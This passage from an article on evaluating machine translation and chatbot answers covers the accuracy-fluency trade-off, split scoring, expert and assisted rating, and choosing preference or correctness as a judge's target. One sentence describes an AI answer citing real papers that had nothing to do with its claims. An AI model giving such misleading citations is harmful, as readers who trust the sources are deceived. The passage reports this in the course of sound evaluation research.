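In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue that no single measure can lead to translations that are both fully accurate and fully natural. They call a system perfectly natural if nobody can distinguish its output, taken as a whole, from text originally written in the target language. The most accurate system must convey whatever the source language expresses, so its output would match such text only by an unlikely coincidence. For example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" specifies that the teacher is a woman. The translation "My teacher is nice" omits this, while "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd.

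They describe the limit with a function:

A(N) = the highest accuracy of any system whose naturalness is at least N

Raising N leaves fewer systems to choose from, so A(N) can only fall or stay level. Under a mild condition on how naturalness is measured, the curve also provably bends downwards, so each equal gain in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last. A poor system is well below the curve and can improve on both measures at once.

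The proof does not carry over directly to chatbots. A translator has to preserve the source's meaning, whereas a chatbot can usually correct an error about boiling water without making the sentence clumsier. The main reason to score chatbots separately on correctness and fluency is that a developer needs to know whether to fix the facts or the language.

#### What separate scores reveal

*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) examined five sets of expert ratings from the translation competition. In 26% to 33% of the pairs of systems, one system was more accurate and the other more fluent. The system with the higher combined score was also the more accurate one in 96% of pairs on average, and the more fluent one in 76%. The combined score agreed with accuracy more often partly because the systems differed more in accuracy than in fluency.

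When the researchers constructed systems that differed mainly in fluency, the combined score agreed with accuracy in only 62% of pairs and with fluency in 82%. The same scoring rule can therefore reward different qualities depending on which systems are compared. Likewise, if the models used to test an automated judge differ mostly in fluency, the judge could agree well with people's overall ratings while being poor at finding errors.

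The clearest benefit appears in a study of English-to-Russian translation. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional translators score a human translation and seven machine translations for accuracy and fluency, each out of 100. Five of the eight results were:

| Translator | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
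| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |

The human and Dubformer tie on average, but the human was more fluent and Dubformer more accurate. Yandex scores higher than GPT-4 on average, although GPT-4 was more accurate. GPT-4 would rank above Yandex if accuracy carried more than about 65% of the weight, which is close to the two thirds in the invented example. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, and the study covers only one language pair.

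Popov and colleagues also found larger differences between systems than the competition's raters had. The competition's ratings divided the eight translators into only two statistically distinct groups. The researchers' staff used the same single-score method and found six, while the professionals' averaged scores gave seven. Most of the improvement therefore came with better-qualified raters who took more time, rather than with separating the scores.

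Separate scores are also of little use if raters don't judge each quality separately. Lim and colleagues cite earlier findings that people could hardly distinguish accuracy from fluency, and the judges that Feuer and colleagues tested gave style scores almost identical to their overall scores. One solution is to give each judge only the information it needs for its score. Shayegh and colleagues trained a fluency measure that uses the translation but not the source. For chatbots, one judge could rate only the language while another compared the claims with a reference answer.

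### Experts, reference answers and assisted checking

Expert raters can catch errors that lay raters miss, though some of their advantage comes from spending more time. In the Russian study, the competition's raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each translation and marked 0.65 errors per passage. Popov and colleagues' staff took about two and a half minutes and marked 3.34. The professional translators took more than six minutes and marked 4.66.

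There was no answer key, so some of the extra errors may be matters of opinion. The professionals marked 65% of the errors the staff had marked, and the staff marked 52% of the errors the professionals had marked. An automated checker based on GPT-4o marked 44% of the professionals' list, while the competition's raters marked 21%. Training a judge to imitate those hurried raters could have made it worse at finding errors.

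Experts' overall preferences are harder for an automated judge to predict than their judgments about specific faults. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts rated each of 100 samples. GPT-5 Thinking matched the majority preference 75.3% of the time (kappa = 0.44), and Claude 4 Sonnet matched it 50.0% of the time (kappa = 0.08). But when the experts said an answer failed a specific requirement, the automated judges agreed in 89% to 98% of cases. The judges were stricter than the experts, failing some answers that the experts passed.

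Both companies have turned to experts. On Surge's Antidote, lawyers, doctors and engineers rate answers to questions from their own work and may spend hours on one response. In one case, specialists clicked on an answer's citations and found real papers that had nothing to do with its claims. Surge gives examples but no figures for how often its experts agree. *Studying the Frontier* describes a separate LMArena ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. Those users are more likely to recognise an error, but they still vote for the answer they prefer.

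Reference answers are usually cheaper because many raters can reuse them. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, they greatly improved automated judges' verdicts, even on questions the judge had answered wrongly. Human raters need the relevant fact in a form they can use. Readers in Wen and colleagues' study had the whole passage but still approved many wrong answers, because three minutes was too little time to search about 5,000 tokens. That study's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

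An AI assistant could help people check answers by breaking the task into parts, criticising the answer or writing tests. In Wen and colleagues' pilot, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the full benchmark had about 34 per problem. More and harder tests would have exposed many of the faulty programs. But Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such assistance had not tried it on subtle, misleading errors.

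Assistance should work best when a rater can recognise an error once it is pointed out, as native speakers often did in *JuICE*. It is less reliable when the rater cannot check the assistant's criticism, because the rater must then decide which model to believe.

### Which target suits which use?

It makes sense for a judge to predict human preferences when the decision is about tone, format or wording, or when the goal is to forecast which version of a chatbot users will choose. The ratings should come from the people who will use the chatbot, in their own languages. The form of the ratings should also match the decision, so a developer choosing between two versions should have people compare them instead of scoring each separately. Preference is also a reasonable target for stories and other creative work, which often have no correct answer.

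Correctness is the better target when people will act on an answer they cannot check, such as medical advice, legal information or code that handles money. It is also a safer reward in training, if the judge can establish it. For these uses, a pass mark often makes more sense than a weighted average. If an answer must score at least 0.8 for correctness, Y fails however well it reads. The judge can then use preference to choose between the answers that pass. Clarity may also need a pass mark where a misreading could do harm.

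Public rankings serve people with different needs, so they should show both scores. Flamich and colleagues note that scientific and legal translation favours accuracy, while literary translation may benefit from a more natural flow. The same reader might want one ranking for translating contracts and another for translating novels.

Neither reproducing nor correcting human preferences works well for questions about contested values, because there is no reference answer and a majority vote may depend on which raters took part. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend first checking whether people answer consistently when a question is repeated or reworded. If their answers are consistent but they disagree with one another, a judge that reports how opinion is divided is more informative than one that picks a winner.
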